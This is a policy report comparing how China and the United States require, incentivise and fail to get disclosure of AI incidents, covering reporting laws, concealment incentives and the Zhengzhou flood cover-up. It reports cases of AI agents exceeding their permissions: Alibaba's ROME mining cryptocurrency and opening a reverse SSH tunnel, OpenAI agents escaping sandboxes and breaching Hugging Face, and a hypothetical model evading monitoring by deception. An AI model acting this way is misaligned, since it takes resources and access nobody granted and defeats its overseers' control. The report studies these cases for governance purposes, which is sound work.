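# Concealment and disclosure of AI incidents in China and the United States

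## What an AI incident is and who can be told about it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes harm or could have caused it. An incident that could have caused serious harm but did not is a near miss. Usually, a few people inside the company that built the system learn of an incident first. The news may then reach the company's managers, the government, the public and other governments. A country's information regime is the set of laws, institutions and habits that determine who in the country learns of a failure, how soon and in what detail. China and the United States are home to most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and their information regimes differ greatly. Each country watches the other's AI development for signs of danger, so a failure that stays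 hidden in one can affect decisions in both.

### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mostly over how to treat events that nearly caused harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out terms for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead defines an incident as an event that either did harm or could have done so, and a hazard as a standing condition, such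 as a flaw in a system, that has not yet produced an event.

A near miss often leaves no victim outside the company to complain or sue, so it is the easiest kind of incident for a developer to conceal. Wei and Heim's use of "incident", which includes near misses, therefore suits a report on concealment better.

Laws differ on whether an AI incident must involve actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions and found that the European Union's AI Act counts only harm that has occurred, while the "critical safety incidents" that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report include one kind of deception by a model even if no one has been harmed. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident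 response* (2026), but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

The events that fit the broad definition have little in common. In one of Wei and Heim's examples, AI systems did what criminals wanted and helped them take $25.6 million through fraud. In another, an AI system accidentally deleted all the code of a company that relied on it.

Another case occurred entirely during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools and running programs). Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. When the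 violations recurred across several runs, they matched the firewall's timestamps against the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. Without being asked to, the agent had diverted processors from training to mining and, in one instance, had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from the inside to an outside address that can let someone past the firewall.

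The mining took computing time from Alibaba. Perset and Aranda count an organisation's financial losses as harm to property, so the mining was an incident even on their narrow reading. The tunnel was a near miss, as far as the paper reports. It is harder to say whether the whole affair was one incident or several. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems, and anyone who compares the number of incidents in two countries faces this problem.

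The ROME case also blurs the distinction specialists draw between safety and security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes safety as protecting the world from the AI system, and security as protecting the AI system from attackers. Alibaba's engineers could not tell at first which kind of problem they had. Theft of a frontier model creates both kinds, which is a good reason to keep theft in the definition of an AI incident.

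### Four audiences

A developer's management often doesn't know everything its staff know, though outsiders tend to assume it does. An engineer may see something odd in a log, take it for an ordinary fault and fix it without reporting it. Automated monitors also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Managers therefore depend on staff who notice the event, understand it and are willing to report it.

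A government can learn of an incident through upward reporting, which means telling an authority about it, whether or not the public is also told. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting, which regulations require, from voluntary reporting and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Officials may also discover an incident themselves through inspectors, police or intelligence services.

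Anyone can learn of a publicly disclosed incident, but sometimes few people do. The ROME paper dates from December 2025, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared the following March. The OECD's public incident monitor, which works from news coverage, has an entry with the same date as the Axios article, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). Public databases contain only what somebody has published or chosen to submit, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, while developers can collect far fuller data about their own systems.

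One government can notify another of an incident. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). A foreign government can also learn of an incident from the news or its spies, but it then has to judge how complete its information is.

A hypothetical case makes these routes easier to compare. While a developer is training a research model, the model gains internet access that nobody gave it and reaches other organisations' computer systems. The developer notices, stops the run and closes the gap, and nobody is harmed. These details are the same whether the developer is Chinese or American. The case resembles real events. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on September 20, 2026 an OpenAI agent that was not supposed to have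 internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot.

| Audience | How the news could arrive | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's management | Engineers or automated monitors raise an alarm; an affected organisation complains | Do staff recognise what the logs show, and do they pass it on? |
| The government | The developer reports; an employee reports; an affected organisation calls the authorities; officials find out themselves | Does any duty to report cover an event in which nobody came to harm? |
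| The public | The developer publishes an account; a journalist, an outside researcher or an affected organisation tells the story | Who knows enough to tell it, and may they publish? |
| Foreign governments | The home government notifies them; they read public accounts; their spies find out; the model reached systems in their country | Does the home government know, and does it choose to tell? |

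The organisations whose systems the model reached matter more than their place in the table suggests, because the developer does not control them. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models only on July 20, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no affected outside organisation to disclose the incident.

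### Concealment, ignorance, confidentiality and silence

Concealment means deliberately keeping a known incident from an audience that has a claim to know about it or would act on it. A developer can disclose an incident to one audience while concealing it from another, for example by telling a ministry but not the public, or its customers but not a regulator. The word implies wrongdoing, so it is worth distinguishing concealment from three conditions that can look the same to an outsider.

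An incident can go undisclosed because nobody knows about it. If nobody noticed the model in the hypothetical case reaching outside, nobody concealed anything. People who notice an event but misread it aren't concealing an AI incident either. If Alibaba's engineers had reported an intruder that first morning, they would have been wrong, but they would not have been hiding an AI incident.

The definition of concealment is harder to apply to companies, because people in one part of an organisation may know something that people in another part don't. A team at OpenAI saw disallowed internet access in late May 2026, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. Under the definition, this counts as ignorance on the leaders' part, unless somebody withheld the information on purpose. But if managers signal that they would rather not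 hear about such things, or decide against keeping the logs that would reveal them, there may be no known incident to conceal. This deliberate ignorance has the same effect as concealment without quite meeting the definition, and an outsider has little chance of proving it.

Confidentiality means telling some audiences about an incident under public rules that keep it from others. The usual model comes from aviation. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has proposed a voluntary reporting hub for AI inspired partly by the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Such arrangements exist because, as Wei and Heim argue, people will not volunteer information that they expect to be fined for. Confidentiality differs from concealment because the people who are not told about the event still know the rule and can object to it.

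Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case reports at once to a ministry, which classifies the report as secret under a published law broad enough to cover almost anything. This is confidentiality in form, because anyone can read the law, but it amounts to concealment from the public. People outside the ministry cannot tell whether such reports exist, what sort of events they describe or when the secrecy ends, and a law this broad gives them nothing specific to object to. The judgement would change if the ministry published even a yearly count of reports by type.

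The remaining condition is mere silence, where the developer has no duty to speak and nobody has asked. Companies say nothing about most of what goes wrong inside them, and calling all of that concealment would make the word meaningless. But the definition also covers withholding news from people who would act on it. A developer that keeps quiet because the owners of the affected systems would start checking for damage, or because officials would halt the training run, is concealing the incident even if no law requires a report. Whether silence counts as concealment therefore depends on the developer's motive, which is what outsiders are least able to see.

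One real case falls near the line between silence and concealment. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, while OpenAI dealt with the fallout of the Hugging Face attack, it withheld an incident in which a model took over a wiki page as a message board for AI agents. A developer can reasonably wait until it understands an event, but the wiki's owners had an obvious use for the information, as did anyone trying to judge how far the behaviour in the Hugging Face attack extended. Whether or not any law required a report, a delay of weeks in those circumstances looks more like concealment than silence.

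### Why "China hides, America discloses" is too coarse

In China, the Communist Party has authority over the state. Its propaganda authorities direct what newspapers, broadcasters and internet platforms may carry, and its personnel departments control which officials are appointed and promoted. Because officials' careers depend on their superiors rather than voters, they have reason to worry about bad news from their own district or ministry.

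The United States divides power between the federal government and fifty states, so California can impose a reporting duty that neither its neighbours nor the federal government imposes. The First Amendment to the Constitution prevents governments from censoring most of what the press publishes, but it does not require companies to tell the press anything.

Whether the government learns of an incident is a separate question from whether the public does. These facts could be summarized as China hiding incidents and America disclosing them, but that summary confuses the two questions. A government can require incidents to be reported to it within hours and still tell the public nothing. Where the press is free but nobody has a duty to report, officials may learn of an incident only if a newspaper reports it.

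For some years the two countries came close to that pattern on paper. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, while the United States had only proposals. California and New York have since passed laws. But the Chinese regulation that Wei and Heim cite, from August 2023, requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, which is closer to censorship than to accident reporting. It does not ensure that Beijing would learn of a model that escaped during training.

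Individual cases do not follow the shorthand either. A Chinese team published the account of ROME in its own technical paper, while an American company withheld the wiki incident for weeks. These two cases are weak evidence of what is usual in either country, and a team that publishes one embarrassing episode may have withheld others. The shorthand is most accurate about disclosure to the public. An American editor who learned of the hypothetical case could print it over the government's objections, while a Chinese editor could not safely defy the Party by printing it. Whether either government would already know depends on what its law requires developers to report.

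## Reporting to the government: Chinese and American rules

A Chinese company has at most four hours to report a serious network failure to the authorities, while California gives developers of frontier models fifteen days to report certain AI incidents. These deadlines apply to different events, so the shorter one does not show that China is stricter about AI. The Chinese rule covers an AI failure only if the failure does enough damage to a network or the data on it. California's rule is specific to AI but covers very few of the things that can go wrong.

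### China's four-hour rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures in September 2025, effective November 1. They apply to every "network operator" in China, including foreign companies, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Huld's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* defines the term as any company that builds or runs a network in China or provides services over the internet. An AI developer with its own servers or a public chatbot qualifies. Huld adds that several older laws already required reporting, and that the measures mainly specify who reports to whom and how fast.

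The measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or the data and applications in them, and that negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, human error, a natural disaster or a software defect. An AI model that damaged a network through its own unexpected behaviour could therefore count.

An operator that learns of an incident must first grade it. The grading guide has four tiers, and reaching any one threshold is enough to put an incident in a tier. Some of the thresholds are:

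| Tier | Personal data leaked | Direct losses | Daily life disrupted | Must the operator report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 100 million people | 100 million yuan | 10 million people | Yes |
| Major | 10 million people | 20 million yuan | 1 million people | Yes |
| Relatively large | 1 million people | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 100,000 people | Yes |
| General | Below these figures | Below these figures | Below these figures | No |

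(For daily life in the "major" tier, Morgan Lewis gives 10 million people, the same as in the tier above. Huld's figure of 1 million fits the scale better.)

An incident is also reportable if critical infrastructure stops working entirely for more than ten minutes. The same applies to an attack that plants illegal or harmful information on a news site or online platform, once people have viewed it 10,000 times or forwarded it 1,000 times. These thresholds are low compared with a loss of 5 million yuan, which shows how much of the scheme concerns control of information.

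The deadline depends on the operator. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report to the police and to the department responsible for protecting their sector. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own department's cybersecurity office. All other operators, which would normally include an AI company, have four hours to report to the CAC's provincial office. If the incident is in either of the top two tiers, the office that receives the report must pass it to the national authorities, within 30 minutes for critical infrastructure and within an hour in the other cases. In Huld's table, the operator's deadline runs from when the incident occurred, so a company that discovers a breach weeks later could not meet it.

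The report itself is fairly demanding. The operator must identify the affected system and describe what happened, when and where, how severe it was, and what the operator has done about it. It must also supply:

- the likely course of the incident and the further harm it could do;
- a preliminary analysis of the cause;
- clues for tracing the source, such as possible attackers, attack paths and vulnerabilities;
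- its plans for a further response, and any help it needs;
- the steps it has taken to secure the site of the incident.

An operator that cannot work all this out in time may send the basic facts first. It must then file a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident, covering causes, damage, accountability and lessons learned. Operators must also contractually require outside suppliers of security and maintenance services to report problems to them promptly. Members of the public can call a hotline.

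The measures set no fines and rely on those in the older laws. Huld puts the range for companies at 50,000 to 50 million yuan, with the highest fines for incidents that involve personal information. The personal information law also allows a fine of 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. Under the same law, individual managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan in severe cases and can lose the right to hold senior posts. Huld's figures predate an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, that raised the top fine under that law to 10 million yuan. If late, missing or false reports lead to serious consequences, the company and the people responsible face heavier penalties. Otherwise, a company that hides an incident risks only the ordinary fine.

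Regulators may reduce or waive the penalty for an operator that reports on time. To qualify, according to Morgan Lewis, the operator must also have taken reasonable precautions beforehand, followed its emergency plan and effectively reduced the harm. A company that knows its precautions were poor therefore has less to gain from reporting. Huld warns that a report can also lead to an investigation into other breaches of data law, as happened to the fashion company Dior.

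### AI failures that the Chinese rules miss

Two other Chinese regulations deal directly with AI, and both require reports mainly about content and its misuse. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who use the service for illegal activities, and report them. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. A provider that finds illegal or harmful material must keep records and report it. If someone has used the service to spread false information, the provider must also publish a correction. Neither regulation sets a deadline in hours.

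The generative AI measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. Much of what worries safety researchers happens at this exempt stage, while a model is being trained or is used only by the developer's own staff.

China's revised National Emergency Response Plan, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) published in February 2025, names AI security among the risks that the authorities should guard against. But the plan mainly organises the work of officials. It does not give AI developers a list of reportable events, thresholds or a deadline, so it becomes useful only after somebody has told an official about a problem.

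Several kinds of AI failure therefore fall outside the Chinese rules. A model can deceive its developer during training, or be found in pre-release tests to be capable of helping design a biological weapon, without damaging any network or publishing illegal content. If a model escapes but does little damage, the incident falls in the "general" tier, which carries no duty to report. The cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's agent ROME would probably fall there too, unless the lost computing time was worth 5 million yuan.

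It is less clear whether a company would have to report the theft of a frontier model. A model costs far more than 5 million yuan to train, but a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the company could argue that it had suffered no direct loss. It would still have to report the theft if the authorities regarded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as "important data" whose theft seriously threatened national security.

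The grading guide also contains a catch-all for other cybersecurity incidents that pose a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. Officials could use it to claim afterwards that a company should have reported almost any dangerous event on a network. The catch-all is less useful for getting early warnings than for punishing companies, because an engineer with four hours to decide whether to report would have to guess how officials would later see the event.

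### California: four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in a database of AI legislation, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
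- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

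Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that must be reported before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world and spent six months preparing to use them, SB 53 would not require a report of the theft during those months, because nobody would have died or been injured yet. So narrow a definition is hard to reconcile with the legislature's statement in the same act that prompt reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

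A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply to the theft example, because it also covers only critical safety incidents.

The state's report form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. The law does not require a review of causes and lessons like China's 30-day review, so the state could receive a timely report and still learn little about how to prevent similar incidents.

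Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office, every three months by default, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries could alert officials to a dangerous pattern before it led to a reportable incident, but only if the developer had assessed the risk and described it candidly.

A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this class. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

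The law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public doesn't see them directly. The legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, it must also produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This is confidentiality rather than concealment, since anyone can read the rule and ask what the annual report contains. But the law doesn't require a breakdown by type of incident, and because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out many details to keep the companies anonymous.

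SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore stay silent in public about an incident, but it risks breaking the law if it denies that the incident happened. Employees who assess or manage these risks have some legal protection if they tell the authorities, and anyone may submit a report through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

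### New York: the same incidents, a shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

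The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not yet bind developers in December 2026. It uses California's four types of incident almost word for word and gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger improves on California's "discovering" because a company cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion. The deadline for an imminent risk of death or serious injury is 24 hours, as in California.

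New York also exempts the reports from its public records law, and penalties again apply only to large developers. The first annual report with anonymised information is due on January 1, 2028, a year after California's. The new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident, so New York could require more detail without passing another law. Unlike SB 53, the act does not protect employees who report.

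The act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A Chinese company whose model met the computing threshold and was available there would have the same duty as an American one. But it is unclear how New York would discover an incident inside a laboratory in Hangzhou or collect a fine for it.

### Federal law: bills, but no duty to report

Davis Polk found no federal standard for reporting AI incidents when it reviewed New York's final law, and Congress has not enacted one since. Federal politicians have spent much of the past year arguing over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones. An executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission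 sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on November 29 that none of these attempts was a statute. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect in January. Both could still change, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it.

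The main proposal in Congress has shifted towards leaving states more power. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office named the California and New York laws, and one from Illinois, as the bill's targets. In November, Broadband Breakfast reported, Trahan instead called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. It is not settled who would decide which laws are more protective.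 None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The question passes in January to a House with a Democratic majority.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill, would close the largest gap in the state laws by counting unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents whether or not anyone is injured. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so delaying a report could increase the penalty. However, neither the bill nor the two state laws define "loss of control". A developer that shut down a misbehaving model within an hour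 could therefore argue that it had never lost control.

Another House proposal, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), addresses near misses more directly. Its June 2026 text would require reports of some events in which only luck prevented serious harm to national security or public safety. Its examples of luck include a third party's actions and a user's lack of skill or lack of bad intent. The clause would not apply if the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. This distinction is sensible if regulators have limited time, but it leaves developers to judge whether safeguards or luck prevented the harm, and they have an obvious reason to credit their safeguards.

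The federal government has another way to learn about dangerous models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Officials evidently have considerable power over a release once they are worried about a model.

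Access before release does not replace incident reporting, because an examiner who tests a finished model may find no trace of something it did in training four months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework also requires developers to disclose such events. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This goes beyond keeping incident reports confidential, because the administration is withholding the rules themselves.

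### What developers have promised

Developers in both countries have also made written commitments that go beyond the law in a few places. Most American promises to notify the government concern dangerous capabilities rather than accidents. In the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to work towards sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, said only that the company "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an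 unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Both companies' promises depend on what a model can do, so a model could misbehave seriously without triggering either one. The promises would be most useful when a model had an alarming capability but nothing had yet gone wrong, which is also when SB 53 requires the least.

The main Chinese commitments are collective. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed the *AI Safety Commitments* of the AI Industry Alliance of China. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their practices and support safety research, but did not promise to notify the government of incidents. The Beijing developer Zhipu AI went a little further when it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at the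 Seoul summit in May 2024. Under that document, companies should share details that are too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate", which leaves the decision almost entirely to the company.

On paper, the leading American developers have promised their government somewhat more than Chinese developers have promised theirs. I would not infer much from this about what each government learns, since Chinese regulators can question a company whether or not it has signed anything.

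California's law makes the American promises partly enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow it. That includes breaking any promise in the framework to notify the government. The risk of a fine also gives companies' lawyers a reason to write "aims to" instead of "will" in these frameworks.

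### The hypothetical case under each law

We can apply these rules to the hypothetical research model that reaches other organisations' systems during training without harming anyone, assuming the model is large enough for the American laws to apply.

| Rule | Must the developer report? | To whom, and by when? | Would the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's incident reporting measures | Probably not, since the damage is below the thresholds | If it crossed one: the CAC's provincial office, within 4 hours | No general duty to publish |
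| China's generative AI rules | No, since the model is not available to the public | – | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Only as part of anonymised information in an annual report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | As in California, from 2028 |
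| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | Yes, if the event counts as loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce, perhaps within 72 hours | Uncertain |

The 72-hour figure in the last row comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The commentary interprets the bill as covering any escape from a sandbox, the closed environment where a developer runs a model it does not yet trust.

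In California, whether a developer must report a model's escape depends on how the model got out. The developer doesn't have to report the escape if the model simply used a connection that an engineer had left open. If the model disguised its traffic to evade monitoring software, there is a good case that the developer must report it, provided the episode also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the escape meets these conditions, using logs that nobody outside the company has seen. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could describe the disguise as a quirk of the training process, and officials would have no reason to ask about it.

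Under China's rules, whether an incident must be reported depends almost entirely on the damage it does, whatever the cause. Suppose the model had copied the personal records of 1.2 million people from one of the systems it reached. In China, the organisation that held the records would have to tell the CAC within four hours, and the personal information law would require it to notify the people affected if the leak might harm them. SB 53 would still require no report unless the model had used deception, because stolen records are neither a bodily injury nor, at that scale, a catastrophe. California's ordinary data-breach law would probably apply instead. It requires businesses to notify residents whose personal information an unauthorised person has acquired, and the state's Attorney General posts copies of notices about larger breaches online. Californians would then be more likely to hear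 of the escape through the data-breach law than through SB 53, though the notice might not mention that an AI model had taken the records.

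## When those who must report hide the facts

Chinese and American rules both rely on the people with the most to lose to report incidents. A developer that assesses its own incidents will report them reliably only if the people who know the facts expect to lose less by reporting them than by hiding them.

### The choice facing someone who knows

Let A be the loss from an incident once the authorities know about it, including fines, lawsuits, a lost promotion or a halted project. Let C be the extra penalty for having concealed it, and p the chance that somebody finds out. Reporting brings a certain loss of A and hiding brings an expected loss of p × (A + C), so those who must report gain by hiding the incident whenever p × (A + C) is less than A.

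Suppose a company would pay $4 million if it reported an incident, and another $5 million on top of that if it were caught hiding one. If the chance of exposure is 50 percent, hiding has an expected cost of $4.5 million, so the company does better to report. Now suppose the government raises the penalty for the incident itself to $10 million but leaves the penalty for concealment and the chance of exposure unchanged. Reporting then costs $10 million and hiding has an expected cost of $7.5 million, so the company does better to hide. This happens because a company that reports always pays the higher penalty, while one that hides pays it only half the time.

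Heavier penalties for accidents can still be worthwhile, because they give people a reason to prevent accidents. But prevention and concealment both reduce the number of reported accidents, so a government whose figures fall after a crackdown cannot tell from the figures alone which one caused the fall.

Reporting is the cheaper choice only if C, the penalty for concealment, exceeds A × (1 − p) / p, where A is the cost to the company if the incident becomes known and p is the chance of exposure. If that chance is 50 percent, the penalty must be larger than A. If it is 10 percent, the penalty must be more than nine times A. California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report looks small in comparison. If admitting an incident would delay a model's release at a cost of $50 million, a company that saw a 90 percent chance of exposure would expect to lose $45.9 million by hiding it and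 $50 million by reporting it. Governments can also reduce A for those who come forward, as China's cybersecurity measures do for some operators.

This calculation leaves out conscience, which leads some people to report even when doing so harms them badly. It also treats the company as one person making one decision. A manager may lose a job over an incident while the shareholders pay the fine, and the decision whether to report comes up again every day. Someone who has hidden an accident for a week has already incurred part of the penalty for concealment, so confessing now brings a heavier penalty than confessing on the first day would have.

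### Death ceilings

In China, the officials who report accident figures are often people whose careers depend on them. By the early 2000s, accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces were killing Chinese workers at an alarming rate. In 2004 the government created safety targets known as "death ceilings" to motivate local officials, according to *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview with the economist Raymond Fisman.

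Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the programme in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). Each province received a ceiling for each category of accidental death, and exceeding it could hold back its officials' promotions. If officials report honestly, totals slightly above the ceiling should be about as common as totals slightly below it. With a ceiling of 500, for example, a province should report 503 deaths about as often as 497. In every category, Fisman and Wang found far fewer reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it.

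Better safety could explain a general fall in deaths, but it would not normally produce a break right at the ceiling. If deaths neared the ceiling in December, officials could cause such a break without falsifying figures by closing mines until January. That seems unlikely to explain the pattern in every category, because officials cannot easily prevent traffic deaths, for example, in the same way. The break is therefore good evidence that officials manipulated the figures, though we cannot tell from it how many deaths they hid.

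China's cybersecurity measures create a similar temptation. Companies estimate their own losses, so one that honestly arrives at 5.2 million yuan has a reason to lower its estimate below the reporting threshold of 5 million. Fisman and Wang's test would not detect this, because incidents just below the threshold produce no reports to count.

### Zhengzhou, July 2021

On July 20, 2021, 624 millimetres of rain fell on Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, nearly as much as the city normally gets in a year. This report includes the resulting flood, though it was not an AI incident, because the central government investigated how local officials had reported it and published the results.

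The rules required Zhengzhou to count the dead and missing every day and report the total to its superiors. More than a week after the flood, it had reported 97 deaths, according to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*. The official toll then jumped from 99 to 302 in three days, and residents began to question the figures. In August the State Council opened an investigation, according to Bloomberg News' *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood*. The final count was 398 dead or missing in Henan, 380 of them in Zhengzhou.

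Concealment explained only part of the difference between 97 and 380. Rescuers had not yet found some of the victims, and some reports were late. According to the investigators, officials deliberately left 139 cases, more than a third of Zhengzhou's total, out of the figures they passed on. *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (Zhengzhou Daily, 2022), an interview with the investigators by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the city government hid 75 of these cases, county governments 49, and townships and urban subdistricts 15.

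The officials had reason to hide deaths, because an accurate count would have shown how many people died while Zhengzhou delayed declaring its highest level of emergency, which it did at 4:30 p.m. on July 20. In the four hilly county-level cities under its control, 251 people died or went missing, and the investigators found that more than 90 percent of those losses occurred between 1 and 3 p.m. Most of the victims across the city died in scattered places while going about their normal day, which probably made their deaths easier to leave out than the 14 nationally known deaths in a flooded subway train.

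One township hid the cause of deaths rather than the number. Floodwater entered an aluminium plant in Dengfeng and met molten metal, causing an explosion that killed five people. The township's Party committee and government did not truthfully report how the five had died, and improperly used reconstruction money to compensate their families.

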